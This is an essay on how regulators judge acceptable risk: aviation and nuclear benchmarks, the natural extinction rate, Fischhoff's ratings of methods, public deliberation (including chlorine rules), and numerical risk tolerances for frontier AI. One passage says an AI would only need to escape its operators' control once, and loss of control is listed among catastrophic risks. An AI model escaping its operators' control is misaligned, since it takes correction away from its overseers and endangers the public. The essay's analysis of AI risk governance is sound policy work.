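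The best-known aviation figure applies to any single failure that could destroy an airliner. Guidance for certifying large aircraft asks that each such failure have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers who chose this figure bootstrapped it. Past airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The engineers wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind:

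limit for each failure = (1 in a million × 1/10) / 100 = 1 in a billion

The engineers avoided the splitting problem by setting the total before they divided it. An AI developer could do the same by setting a total for catastrophic risk and then dividing it among biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the developer instead copied only the final figure and applied it to each danger it could think of, the total would depend on how many dangers it listed.

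The figure also means something different for another activity. If an aircraft has 100 such possible failures, each expected once per billion hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year can expect one accident a year from its systems, which might kill a few hundred people. If people used an AI model for 10 billion hours a year, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow ten catastrophes a year. Hours of use may also be the wrong unit, because an AI would only have to escape its operators' control once.

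Nuclear figures have a similar problem. The NRC has long used 1 in 10,000 a year as a guideline for how often a reactor's core may suffer severe damage. But core damage may not kill anyone, since the containment building may hold the radioactive material, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. If the same figure were the limit on the chance of an AI killing all 8 billion people, it would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year. A limit of one in a million a year would still allow 8,000.

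These benchmarks are more useful as a test of a developer's evidence. An aircraft manufacturer cannot fly a new design for a billion hours, which would take one aircraft more than 100,000 years, so it calculates the risk from the recorded failure rates of pumps, valves and computers. A developer who claims that a model is as safe as an airliner should be able to show equivalent evidence. For the catastrophic risks of AI, very little such evidence exists so far. Even if a developer had it, it would show only that the model's risk was as low as that of flying, not that the risk was acceptable. Passengers accept the risk of flying because it gets them across an ocean in a few hours and because they can decide not to board.

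### The natural extinction rate

Extinction has a natural benchmark of its own. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how likely humanity is to die out in any year from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, including causes nobody has thought of. They reasoned from how long people have survived. If the yearly risk μ is constant, then:

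chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* originated about 2 million years ago, and applying the same one-in-ten threshold to that period gives a probable upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

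Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors used several models to test the objection that scientists will always find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is, because a species has to survive for a long time before it produces them. Where scientists can arise by chance at any time, this bias raises the limit by less than a factor of two, even if they usually take far longer than 200,000 years to appear. In a very dangerous world, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually early, and those scientists would find a short record. The objection succeeds only if early scientists are almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe. Fossils also support the low figures. Even a high estimate for mammals gives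 a typical species a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction a year.

These limits do not cover dangers that people create. For example, the paper cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one in three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate the authors consider possible.

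The natural rate would make a bad standard of acceptable risk, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not propose it as one. They calculated an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower. If it were 1 in 100 million a year, an AI that added 1 in 87,000 a year would multiply the danger more than a thousandfold while appearing to match nature. Ten developers that each added 1 in 87,000 would together add about 1 in 8,700. Humanity also never accepted the natural rate, because it had no choice. Now that people can detect asteroids and perhaps deflect them, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it may be worth paying to reduce natural risks too.

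The estimate of the natural extinction rate is more useful for showing the scale of a risk. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at least 14 times the natural rate and probably hundreds of times. A developer who estimated that chance could not reasonably describe it as another small risk of the kind humanity has always faced.

The natural extinction rate can also improve a comparison of options, such as the earlier one between building advanced AI now and waiting. Waiting ten years would expose people to at most a 1 in 1,400 chance of natural extinction, and probably less than 1 in 8,700. If ten years of safety research would reduce the risk from AI from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, these chances are far too small to justify hurrying so that AI could protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. Ordinary deaths from illness and old age during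 those ten years are a much stronger reason not to wait. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which the natural rate excludes, may also be a stronger reason, though AI could make either less likely or more likely.

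## How the three methods compare

Formal analysis, professional judgment and bootstrapping go wrong in different ways, so a regulator who has to rely on one needs a way to compare them. Fischhoff and colleagues treated choosing a method as another choice among options. They named seven things a method should achieve and scored each method from 0 to 10 on each.

### Seven criteria

A comprehensive method deals with everything that makes decisions about risk hard. The 1980 report lists five difficulties: defining the problem, finding the facts, settling disputed values, predicting how people will behave around the hazard, and knowing how far to trust the final decision. For example, a reactor analysis that covers every valve and pump is not comprehensive if it leaves out what workers might do, such as accidentally starting a fire with a candle.

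A method is logically sound if its conclusion follows from its inputs. Approving a reactor because peanut butter is more dangerous fails this test. A method is practical if it works with the time, money, staff and data people have. The mayor below the cracked dam had only one night, too little time for a decision tree and a sensitivity analysis. A method is open to evaluation if outsiders can find and check its assumptions. They can do this with the value of life in a cost-benefit analysis, but not with an engineer's safety factor.

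Political acceptability and compatibility with institutions are easy to confuse. A method is politically acceptable if the people with a stake in the decision will tolerate it. If they won't, the quality of the analysis may hardly matter. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) describes New Jersey residents who took officials hostage after being left out of a decision about hazardous waste, and reports that public opposition had defeated about half of all attempts to site American oil refineries over ten years. A method is compatible with institutions if agencies, courts and companies can use it under their existing rules. For example, the vinyl chloride ruling of 1987 barred EPA from using cost-benefit analysis to decide what level of emissions was safe, whether or not the public would have accepted the method.

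The last criterion is whether a method helps people learn, so that later decisions are better. The boiler code does this because its committee revises it after accidents.

### The scores

In one of their sets of ratings, Fischhoff and colleagues scored each method's potential, meaning what it could achieve if used well, across hazards of all kinds. Formal analysis scores higher than bootstrapping on every criterion. A regulator who accepted these scores would never choose bootstrapping as the single best method, whichever criteria mattered most to them. Only professional judgment could compete with formal analysis.

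Another set covers a narrower task, deciding the fate of a new technology, and describes how well each method would probably perform in practice:

| Criterion | Professional judgment | Bootstrapping | Formal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Logically sound | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Practical | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Open to evaluation | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Politically acceptable | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compatible with institutions | 6 | 5 | 6 |
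| Conducive to learning | 5 | 5 | 6 |

These numbers are the authors' own judgments. Nobody measured them, and a different five people might have written down different ones.

Professional judgment comes last on five of the seven criteria and ties for last on learning. It does badly here because a professional's opinion is valuable when it draws on experience, and nobody has experience of a new technology. Asking an expert is quick, but the method scores 3 for practicality, since an expert who has never seen the technology work may not give a useful answer. Professional judgment does best on compatibility with institutions, where it ties with formal analysis. Agencies and companies already employ professionals and defer to them.

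Bootstrapping gets a 7 for openness because anyone can look up the old death rates and check the comparison, even if the comparison is bad.

### What the weights can change

To get a single score for each method, a regulator has to decide how much each criterion matters:

score = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + … + (w₇ × r₇)

Here each r is a rating from the table, each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, professional judgment scores 4.1, bootstrapping 5.4 and formal analysis 6.4.

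With these ratings, formal analysis scores at least as high as the other two methods whatever the weights, because neither is rated above it on any criterion. For someone who cares only about practicality and political acceptability, bootstrapping and formal analysis both score 5.

Priorities start to decide the winner once somebody disputes a rating. Suppose a small agency has no analysts of its own, and so gives formal analysis 3 for practicality instead of 5. With equal weights formal analysis still wins, by 6.1 to 5.4. But the agency is in a hurry, so it gives practicality half the total weight and divides the other half equally among the remaining six criteria:

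bootstrapping = (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 5.5) = 5.3

formal analysis = (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 6.7) = 4.8

The 5.5 and 6.7 are the two methods' averages on the other six criteria. Bootstrapping now wins, and would win whenever practicality had more than about 37 per cent of the weight. A residents' group that accepted the agency's ratings but gave half the weight to openness would choose formal analysis, by 6.9 to 6.1.

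An average of this kind also lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another, which is sometimes absurd. A method that cannot produce an answer before the deadline is useless, however open it is. The regulator could set a minimum for practicality and compare only the methods that pass, just as it can apply a fixed limit before comparing plant designs.

### Why the choice of method is political

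The choice of method can change the decision about the home battery. Suppose house fires already kill 3,000 people a year. A regulator who takes past practice as the standard would compare the battery's four expected deaths with that figure and probably let the company sell it without the fireproof casing. Engineers who have spent their careers on household wiring might insist on the casing because they have always worked that way. In the formal analysis, the casing was worth buying at a discount rate of 3 per cent but not at 7.

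Anyone who can guess these answers has a reason to argue about the method before discussing the battery. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that each method favours particular interests and solutions, because it includes some features of the problem and leaves out others. Choosing a method is therefore "a political decision", which carries a message about "who should rule and what should matter". Professional judgment gives power to experts and the clients who hire them, while bootstrapping favours whatever already exists. Formal analysis helps people who can afford analysts, and it tends to leave out losses that nobody has quantified.

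Fischhoff and colleagues thought that debates became much clearer when participants tried to keep politics out by having scientists establish the facts and leaving the values to politicians. But they thought a clean separation was often impossible. What people believe about a hazard affects what they value, and their values affect which facts they look for. For example, a government that cares mainly about jobs will commission studies of employment, and after a few years it will know much more about employment than about cancer.

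Even so, the methods need not be equally good. Shrader-Frechette places writers on risk along a spectrum. At one end are engineers such as Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, who believe that a single rule can settle which risks are acceptable, for instance by ignoring any risk below a certain probability. At the other end are the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who, as she reads them, hold that no way of judging risks is better than another. She rejects both positions by comparing risk with science, where no rule for choosing between theories works in every case but scientists can still have good reasons to prefer one. The ratings only make sense on a middle view like hers, because a value-free method would make the weights unnecessary and there would be no differences to score if all methods were equally good.

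### Several methods as aids

Since nobody knows how to get the right answer, Fischhoff and colleagues advised concentrating on the mistakes that each discipline has learned to spot, and using several methods and points of view together. In *Comparative Evaluation*, a later comparison of methods, Merkhofer (1987) similarly found that the methods' strengths and weaknesses differ too much for any one to be best in an absolute sense.

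For the chemical plant, this might mean asking engineers for new designs, calculating the costs and expected deaths of each, and then checking the result against earlier rulings on similar plants. Design M came from the first step. If the calculation favours L but the agency rejected a plant just like it last year, either the old ruling was wrong or the analyst has missed something. The regulator then knows to check both, which a single method would not have revealed.

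The methods also draw on decisions made outside the agency, such as the wage bargains from which economists infer the value of a life. Fischhoff and colleagues recommended improving those decisions by giving workers and consumers more information about risks and by reforming the law on liability for dangerous products.

Using several methods takes longer, and an official who has three answers can publish the convenient one. The report offers no rule for what to do when the methods still disagree after everyone has checked their work. Using several methods also doesn't help if they all start from the same bad definition of the problem. A 1996 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites the five authors' book on this point. One of its examples is a regulator deciding whether the hazard is a narrow class of chemicals, such as dioxins, or the thousands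 of chlorine compounds that include them. An engineer, a historian of past rulings and an economist could all do careful work on dioxins without asking whether the hazard was the whole group of chlorine compounds.

### What critics made of it

The philosopher Ian Hacking reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in September 1982. He called it the best critical account of the new ways of thinking about risk, and praised its candour about the difficulty of estimating probabilities and telling facts from values. He also thought its authors preferred formal analysis, and he examined their backgrounds and funding. Of the two decision analysts, one headed a branch of a consultancy and the other advised government and industry. The NRC's funding had come through the nuclear division of Union Carbide, a chemical company. Hacking still judged the book independent, but he expected environmental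 groups to class it with the industry's publications.

The scores deserve scrutiny, though not dismissal, because two of the five authors made their living from formal analysis, the method that scored highest, and the scoring scheme is itself a small formal analysis, with options, criteria and numbers. A method built to be comprehensive and logically sound will do well when those are two of the seven criteria. A trade union might have added a criterion for whether the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it. But the authors gave formal analysis only 5 out of 10 for practicality and for political acceptability, which suggests they weren't simply promoting it. Its lead over professional judgment is large enough to survive a good deal of bias, but taking one point off each of its seven scores would leave it level with bootstrapping.

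In *Perceived Acceptability of Risk Analysis as a Decision‐Making Approach*, MacGregor and Slovic (1986) asked participants to rate cost-benefit analysis, risk analysis and the industry's standard practice as ways of deciding about the safety of a consumer product. Participants rated each method for acceptability, logical soundness, completeness and sensitivity to moral concerns. They preferred both formal methods to standard practice, which supports the five authors' ranking. Slovic was one of those five, but these ratings came from the participants. They also found cost-benefit analysis less acceptable than a comparable method that did not spell out the trade-offs between values. Spelling out those trade-offs is what makes an analysis open to evaluation, so a regulator may have to give up some acceptability to get more openness.

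MacGregor and Slovic also found that people thought better of every method when it led to a safer product. This bears on Hacking's most serious complaint, that the book seemed to put quicker decisions ahead of right ones. Hacking pointed to its closing plea for research money, which cites the cost of a day's delay in restarting a nuclear plant. One sentence in a request for funds is weak evidence of what five people wanted. Still, all seven criteria describe the process of deciding, and none measures whether fewer people die when regulators use the method. One could reply that nobody can run the same country twice with different methods and count the deaths, and that a comprehensive and sound method ought to do better in the long run. The second claim is plausible, but the ratings do not test it.

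Hacking also objected that the authors wrote about what "society" needs as though there were only one society. The same objection applies to any single set of weights. The agency and the residents' group in the earlier example want different methods, and the table doesn't determine whose priorities should count.

### From new technologies to frontier AI

The authors were thinking of technologies such as reactors, which a government agency could refuse to license. Frontier AI resembles these in the way that matters most for professional judgment, since nobody has experience of a catastrophe caused by AI. But many decisions inside an AI company are routine. Adjusting a classifier that screens for dangerous requests is closer to revising a boiler code than to judging the first reactor, and the judgment of staff who have done it many times deserves higher scores than the table gives. The low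 scores fit better when a company is deciding whether to build systems that could automate its own research.

Bootstrapping probably deserves a lower rating than it has in the table. Even a new reactor can be compared with old reactors and coal plants, but the figures people borrow for AI come from airliners and power stations.

Of formal analysis's scores, the 8 for openness carries over best, because anyone who doubts Jones's estimate of the acceptable risk of extinction can change the assumed curvature of utility and recalculate. The 8 for comprehensiveness is harder to defend when nobody can list the ways a catastrophe might happen. The 7 for logical soundness is less reassuring than it looks, because a valid calculation can start from an invented probability.

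The scores for compatibility with institutions depend on which institutions exist. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, so professional judgment fits current arrangements very well and perhaps deserves a score above 6. But scoring it that way would give the method credit for leaving the decision with the companies whose products are being judged. If a legislature set up an agency to license AI models and required it to publish its reasons, formal analysis would fit much better than it does now.

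## Deciding by analysis and public deliberation together

Formal analysis, professional judgment and bootstrapping all let a regulator decide how much risk other people will bear, without consulting them. Critics argue that a society legitimately accepts a risk only through a fair procedure that includes the people exposed to it. Suppose a company and a regulator privately settle on plant design M. Even if M is the best design by the neighbours' own values, they can complain that somebody else accepted the risk for them.

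Fischhoff took this complaint seriously in his 1994 article. He thought people were entitled to care as much about how officials reach a decision as about the decision itself, and he expected analysis to make a dispute worse if officials offered it in place of an acceptable political process. A fair procedure is therefore necessary, but it is much harder to argue that it is enough. A fairly run meeting might still approve design L because nobody there had heard of M.

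A dam exposes everyone in the valley to its risks or no one, so its builders cannot proceed only with the people who consent, as a surgeon can. Requiring every resident's consent would give each of them a veto, and anyone with a veto could hold out for more money. Some procedure has to replace individual consent, and somebody has to decide who takes part in it.

### The analytic-deliberative process

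The best-known way to combine analysis and deliberation is the analytic-deliberative process, which a National Research Council committee proposed in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. In this process, technical analysis and discussion among the affected parties shape each other until somebody makes a decision. The committee rejected the usual order, in which scientists first measure the risk and officials then discuss what to do, because it lets scientists choose what to measure before the discussion starts.

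Officials, technical specialists and the committee's "interested and affected parties" all take part. The last group can include people who do not yet know that a decision will affect them, and analysis of who will breathe or drink a pollutant can help to find them. Not everyone has to attend, because representatives can speak for a group. But in *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the report's closing chapter, the committee said that anyone who wants to restrict participation should have to justify it. It also advised paying for travel, time and technical help when people could not otherwise take part.

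Discussion begins with the definition of the problem. In Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor industrial city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator, the state planned to estimate how much risk a proposed soil-cleaning plant would add. Residents objected that they already had more than their share of pollution. According to the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, EPA's regional office then agreed to assess all the city's pollution together. Only this broader definition of the problem could show how the plant's emissions would affect people whose health other factories might already have damaged.

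The next step is to design options and choose which consequences to study. When the Florida Power Corporation wanted a site for a coal-fired power station in 1989, its staff and consultants narrowed the search to 172 areas. The company then consulted a group of community leaders, environmentalists, business people and former officials. The group wanted the station close to already disturbed land, to keep pristine areas undeveloped, a criterion missing from the company's own list. The company adjusted its weights for various criteria to be closer to the group's, and its consultants cut the list to 61 sites, then 21, then six, and then one with two alternates. The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* reports that the new criterion strongly influenced the result.

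The same chapter describes a three-step model that the sociologist Ortwin Renn and his colleagues used in Western Europe, partly for siting waste facilities. Interest groups first list the options and their concerns, without having to agree. Experts then estimate how each option would affect each concern. They give their estimates separately, discuss and revise them, and record their remaining disagreements on video. Finally, panels of citizens, often chosen at random, watch the videos, question the experts, ask for more analysis if they want it, and recommend an option. Ideally, the agency has promised beforehand to follow the recommendation if it can.

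The organisation in charge decides when to end the deliberation. The committee advised it to continue until everyone had had a fair chance to speak and no important new information was coming up, and then to stop even if people still disagreed. Participants can agree at the start on a deadline and a voting rule, such as a majority, a veto for each member, or a "half veto" that takes two members to block a proposal. These agreements make it harder to delay a decision with endless requests for more study, a tactic the committee had seen both interest groups and government agencies use.

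This kind of deliberation informs a decision, but the agency usually still makes it. The committee's proposal is therefore more modest than the claim that people must accept a risk before anyone may expose them to it.

### Chlorine in drinking water

Water utilities add chlorine to kill microbes. The chlorine reacts with natural organic matter in the water, and some of the resulting by-products can cause cancer. In 1992 EPA set up a committee to negotiate a rule on these by-products. According to EPOnline's *Historical perspective* (2000), the committee included utilities, state drinking water agencies, environmental groups, consumer advocates and public health officials.

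EPA had defined the problem as a tradeoff between two risks. If utilities used less chlorine, fewer people would get cancer but more might catch infections, so the task was to set the right limit for each chlorination by-product. Some members rejected this definition. If utilities removed the organic matter first, by protecting rivers and reservoirs or by filtering the water earlier, they could use less chlorine without leaving more microbes alive.

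The committee asked its technical advisers for help, and 23 specialists in water treatment explained the health risks, the available technology and the costs. Their data suggested that protecting the water's sources would help but would not be enough. Although the members never agreed on a single definition of the problem, they agreed on what a good solution had to achieve, including protecting health, treating communities fairly, looking after especially vulnerable people and being affordable. They judged the proposals against this list and recommended both kinds of rule, one to remove organic matter and one to limit the by-products. The National Academies note that nobody had anticipated this outcome.

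*How pure must our water be to be safe to drink?* reports that the limits were 80 parts per billion for trihalomethanes (the best-known group of by-products), 60 for haloacetic acids and 10 for bromate. EPA (1994) published the proposal in July of that year, took written comments until the end of December and scheduled public hearings in Denver and Washington. The rule took effect in 1998, and a new round of negotiation on stricter standards began in 1999.

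The committee members accepted 80 parts per billion as part of a package that also kept the water free of dangerous microbes at a price people could pay, so none of them had to believe that the level was acceptable in itself. Their discussion also added an option that the agency's definition of the problem had left out, as Fischhoff and colleagues had hoped outsiders would do. It is harder to say whether EPA would have written a worse rule alone, because it never wrote one to compare. The millions of people who drank the water took part only through organisations that most of them had not chosen.

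### Fischhoff's test

Fischhoff's 1994 test requires that a technology be worthwhile for each person, which would give those people more weight. He thought it impossible to ask everyone directly, because people face too many technologies to study them all and because anyone who knew that a project depended on their consent could demand an exaggerated payment. Instead, small panels of randomly chosen citizens, rather like juries, would work out general rules over a longer period than an ordinary survey allows. Specialists would then apply the rules to each technology.

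The procedure has three stages. In the first, screening, the panel decides which risks are so small that people want nothing in return for them. In the second, balancing, it decides how much benefit should come with larger risks. Suppose it ignores risks below one in a million a year, and above that level asks for $20 a year in benefits for each one-in-a-million chance of death. A chemical plant adds a risk of 10 in a million for its nearest neighbours:

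required benefit = 10 × $20 = $200 a year

The plant passes the test for a neighbour who works there and earns $2,000 more than she would elsewhere, but not for the man across the road, whose only gain is $50 in lower local taxes. The company can pay him the missing $150 every year or reduce the risk to 2.5 in a million, for which $50 is enough. The plant might have passed a cost-benefit analysis without either change, because her gain is much larger than his loss.

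The third stage, adjusting, deals with problems the rules do not cover. People in a poor town may accept a risk for less money than people in a rich one, so an agency might demand a "poverty premium" for them. The agency might also require any further safety measure that is cheap enough, even after a technology has passed.

Fischhoff objected to *de minimis* limits, but his screening stage also produces a cutoff. Informed citizens choose this one, after considering whether they really do not mind the risk. A useless product with a tiny risk could still pass screening, which is the case he objected to, although the rule about cheap safety measures would catch some such products.

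The test also relies on hypothetical consent. The panel applies the values of people with "reasonable" attitudes to risk, so it overrules someone who would refuse the plant at any price. Fischhoff compares this to the government's power to buy land for a road from an owner who does not want to sell. The comparison is fair about the need for such a power, but the owner still has not agreed. The test protects people from being made worse off by ordinary standards, which is more than most of them get now, although it falls short of consent.

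### Whether participation improves decisions

Many scientists worried that public involvement would produce popular but technically poor decisions. EPA's Science Advisory Board raised this concern with the head of the agency in 1999. To examine it, Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, screened more than 1,800 published case studies of American environmental decisions and selected 239 with enough detail. Three researchers read them and scored each on over 100 features. They compared their scores on about a tenth of the cases, aiming to agree at least two-thirds of the time.

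Beierle combined eight measures into one score for the quality of the outcome. Some concerned the decision itself, such as whether it was more cost-effective than the likely alternative. Others concerned what participants contributed, such as new information or ideas. Of the 172 cases with enough evidence for a score, 117 were high, 24 medium and 31 low. More intensive processes did better:

| Process | Cases scored | Cases with a high score |
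|---|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | 30 | 53% |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 41 | 63% |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 54 | 69% |
| Negotiation or mediation | 47 | 81% |

One successful case dealt directly with acceptable risk. At Fernald in Ohio, where the Department of Energy had to clean up a nuclear weapons plant, a citizens' committee spent two years working out where to put the waste, how people could use the land afterwards and how much contamination could stay. The department credited the resulting plan with saving more than $2 billion. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, by contrast, EPA held public meetings with a tightly controlled agenda, and residents contributed almost nothing to the decision.

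These results are encouraging but do not prove that participation caused the better decisions. None of the cases had a matched decision made without the public. Authors may prefer to write about successes, though Beierle found little sign that this changed the main conclusions. Consensus processes also tend to have more money, more time and more committed members. One of the eight measures was whether some participants gained without anyone losing. That is close to what people mean by consensus, so the measure favors processes that require it. Only 18 cases had enough evidence to judge cost-effectiveness, and half of those scored high.

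The National Academies reviewed a wider body of research in 2008. *The Effects of Public Participation*, the chapter on evidence, finds that more participatory processes broadly do better on the quality of decisions, their legitimacy and people's capacity to take part in future ones. *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), an announcement of the findings, adds that affected people are more likely to regard the decisions as legitimate, which makes the decisions easier to carry out. But the review limited this conclusion to participation "when done well". Participation done poorly "has done more harm than good", according to RCFP's *Research Council* (2008), a notice from an American press freedom group.

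### Five objections

Organised interests may capture the process. A chemical company can send a paid specialist to every meeting for two years, while a nurse who lives nearby has to take time off work to attend. Public funding and independent advisers reduce this advantage, and companies find it harder to lobby a randomly chosen panel whose members they do not know in advance. Whoever writes the agenda and picks the experts still has influence. Participants had good access to information they trusted in only about two-thirds of Beierle's cases.

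Time and expense are reasonable objections to using the full process everywhere. The water rule came into force six years after negotiations began. The National Academies recommend extensive deliberation only for a small number of important decisions. For routine ones, the affected parties can help design a standard procedure that officials apply many times and review periodically. Skipping deliberation can also be expensive if opponents later block the project in court.

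Participants may not resemble the public. In 85 per cent of the cases for which Beierle had data, at least some participants had significant technical expertise. Their expertise is reassuring about the science, but it suggests that many of them were not typical citizens. Random selection helps, but a small panel can easily miss a small group. If 5 per cent of a region's people live next to the plant, a random panel of 25 has a 28 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers should therefore reserve some seats for the people most exposed.

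When every member has a veto, a group can deadlock, which favours anyone who is happy with the existing situation. The water committee couldn't agree on the problem but avoided deadlock by agreeing on criteria. If that fails, the agency can decide alone after an agreed date and publish the arguments on each side. This is less satisfying than consensus, but participants have less reason to stall if they know the agency will act anyway.

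The most difficult objection concerns people who cannot take part. A decision about nuclear waste affects people who will be born centuries from now, and pollution can cross into countries whose citizens have no say. The National Academies ask who should represent future generations but leave that to be decided in each process. Fischhoff suggests calculating the risks and benefits for future people too, or letting present citizens give up something for their sake. An appointed representative can make sure these interests aren't forgotten, but she can't consent for people who never chose her, and no one can check afterwards whether she judged their wishes correctly. The case for a fixed limit or a reversible decision is stronger when those affected cannot take part.

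### Public deliberation about AI

This last objection applies in an extreme form to catastrophic AI risk, because the people exposed include everyone alive and everyone who might live later. So far, developers have made most of the decisions. In Seoul in 2024, they promised to set limits on intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors". Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, complained that the companies still largely defined the thresholds themselves. In one of their examples, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google had chosen the threshold, tested the model against it and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set such thresholds through deliberation.

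Several organisations have tried public deliberation on other questions about AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In the same year Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave. More than 1,500 people in four countries answered a survey before and after discussing the subject with each other and with experts. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss the future of AI in the European Union.

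These exercises show that ordinary people will spend time discussing AI, and that a company can use what they say. None of them decided how much catastrophic risk to accept. Participants in the first two discussed the behavior of a product that its developer was going to offer anyway, and the Belgian panel could only advise. Even the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which hundreds of outside participants helped to draft, leaves each developer to propose its own criteria for acceptable risk.

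A process like Renn's could take on the harder question. Companies, their critics and other interest groups would list the options, including a slower schedule and not building certain systems. Experts who disagree as much as Amodei and LeCun would explain their estimates, and panels in many countries would compare the options. The panels could set the rules that a release has to satisfy and revise them at regular intervals. They could not review every model, since developers release new ones every few months and the water committee needed years. To set and revise the rules well, the panels would need to see evidence about the companies' research, much of which Anthropic did not let METR publish.

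## Setting a numerical limit for AI risk

A regulator or a citizens' panel could set a rule that the risk of catastrophe from an AI release must stay below a certain number. Risk managers call this limit a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that an organisation or regulator says it will bear. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have urged AI companies to adopt one.

### From a tolerance to a safeguard

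In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose first setting a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity for each year. If the severity is hard to measure, the tolerance can instead cap the probability of a described event, for example at a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Most of the team belongs to SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

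Engineers cannot test an AI model for its yearly probability of causing damage, so experts build a risk model that traces the steps from an ability to a harm and estimates each one. They use it to work out which test scores should count as capability thresholds and how strong the safeguards must be at each. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer tolerates a 1 per cent chance a year of $500 million in economic damage. Once its AI model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model from theft to a specified standard.

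Suppose the experts think that a model with this score and no safeguards would bring a 5 per cent chance a year of such damage. Then:

share of the risk that safeguards must remove = 1 − tolerance / risk without safeguards = 1 − 1/5 = 80 per cent

With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a more capable model with a 20 per cent chance of causing the harm would need safeguards that remove 95 per cent of the risk. If the best available safeguards remove only 90 per cent, the developer can build only models whose risk without safeguards is at most 10 per cent. Any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues think developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can mainly adjust the capability. A developer that cannot provide the required safeguards has to halt development until it can.

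A tolerance stated only as a product of probability and severity would treat a 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500 billion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, points out that such a tolerance also fails for extinction, whose severity would appear to be infinite. A usable tolerance for extinction has to either cap the probability directly or put a finite value on survival, as Jones did.

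### The case for a stated limit

The debate began with *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). At that time companies were setting limits on what their models could do, but not on how much harm they would risk. Koessler and colleagues argued that a limit on risk directly addresses the chance of deaths and damage, which is what the public cares about, while a capability is only a proxy for it. A company can also apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that it isn't stricter about one than the other. If it sets the limit before it sees the risk estimate, it will find it harder to justify accepting a high one. A regulator who limits the risk can let companies choose the safeguards, instead of prescribing some that may soon be out of date.

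The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, partly because companies understand their models while governments know more about potential attackers. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and small underestimates multiply, as they did in the battery analysis. Suppose an attack requires five steps and experts rate each a fifth less likely than it is. Their estimate will be about a third of the true risk, so a model with a risk of 3 in 10,000 would just pass a limit of 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step. This makes it harder for one person to skew the total, but it does not help if all the experts are optimistic.

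Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to release. A risk estimate should inform the decision without determining it, at least until the estimates improve. A company might even keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very useful or the estimates are doubtful.

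This is sensible advice about unreliable estimates, but it weakens the argument that a limit prevents companies from rationalising. If a company may set the limit aside for good reasons, it can also rationalise doing so when it is in a hurry. One of their other suggestions would help. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company would have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

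### What regulators and developers have adopted

The European Union's rules require a limit but let the developer choose it. The AI Office's final *Code of Practice* (2025) tells developers who sign it how to judge systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. For each specified risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which its model has not reached, and may add risk estimates to them. It must then explain how the tiers ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss something or users get around the safeguards.

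The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Developers have to estimate probability and severity, but they can use words like "unlikely" and "high" instead of numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers at least have to set their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. They also have to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. These conditions would give a regulator a good reason to reopen a decision, if developers write them specifically enough.

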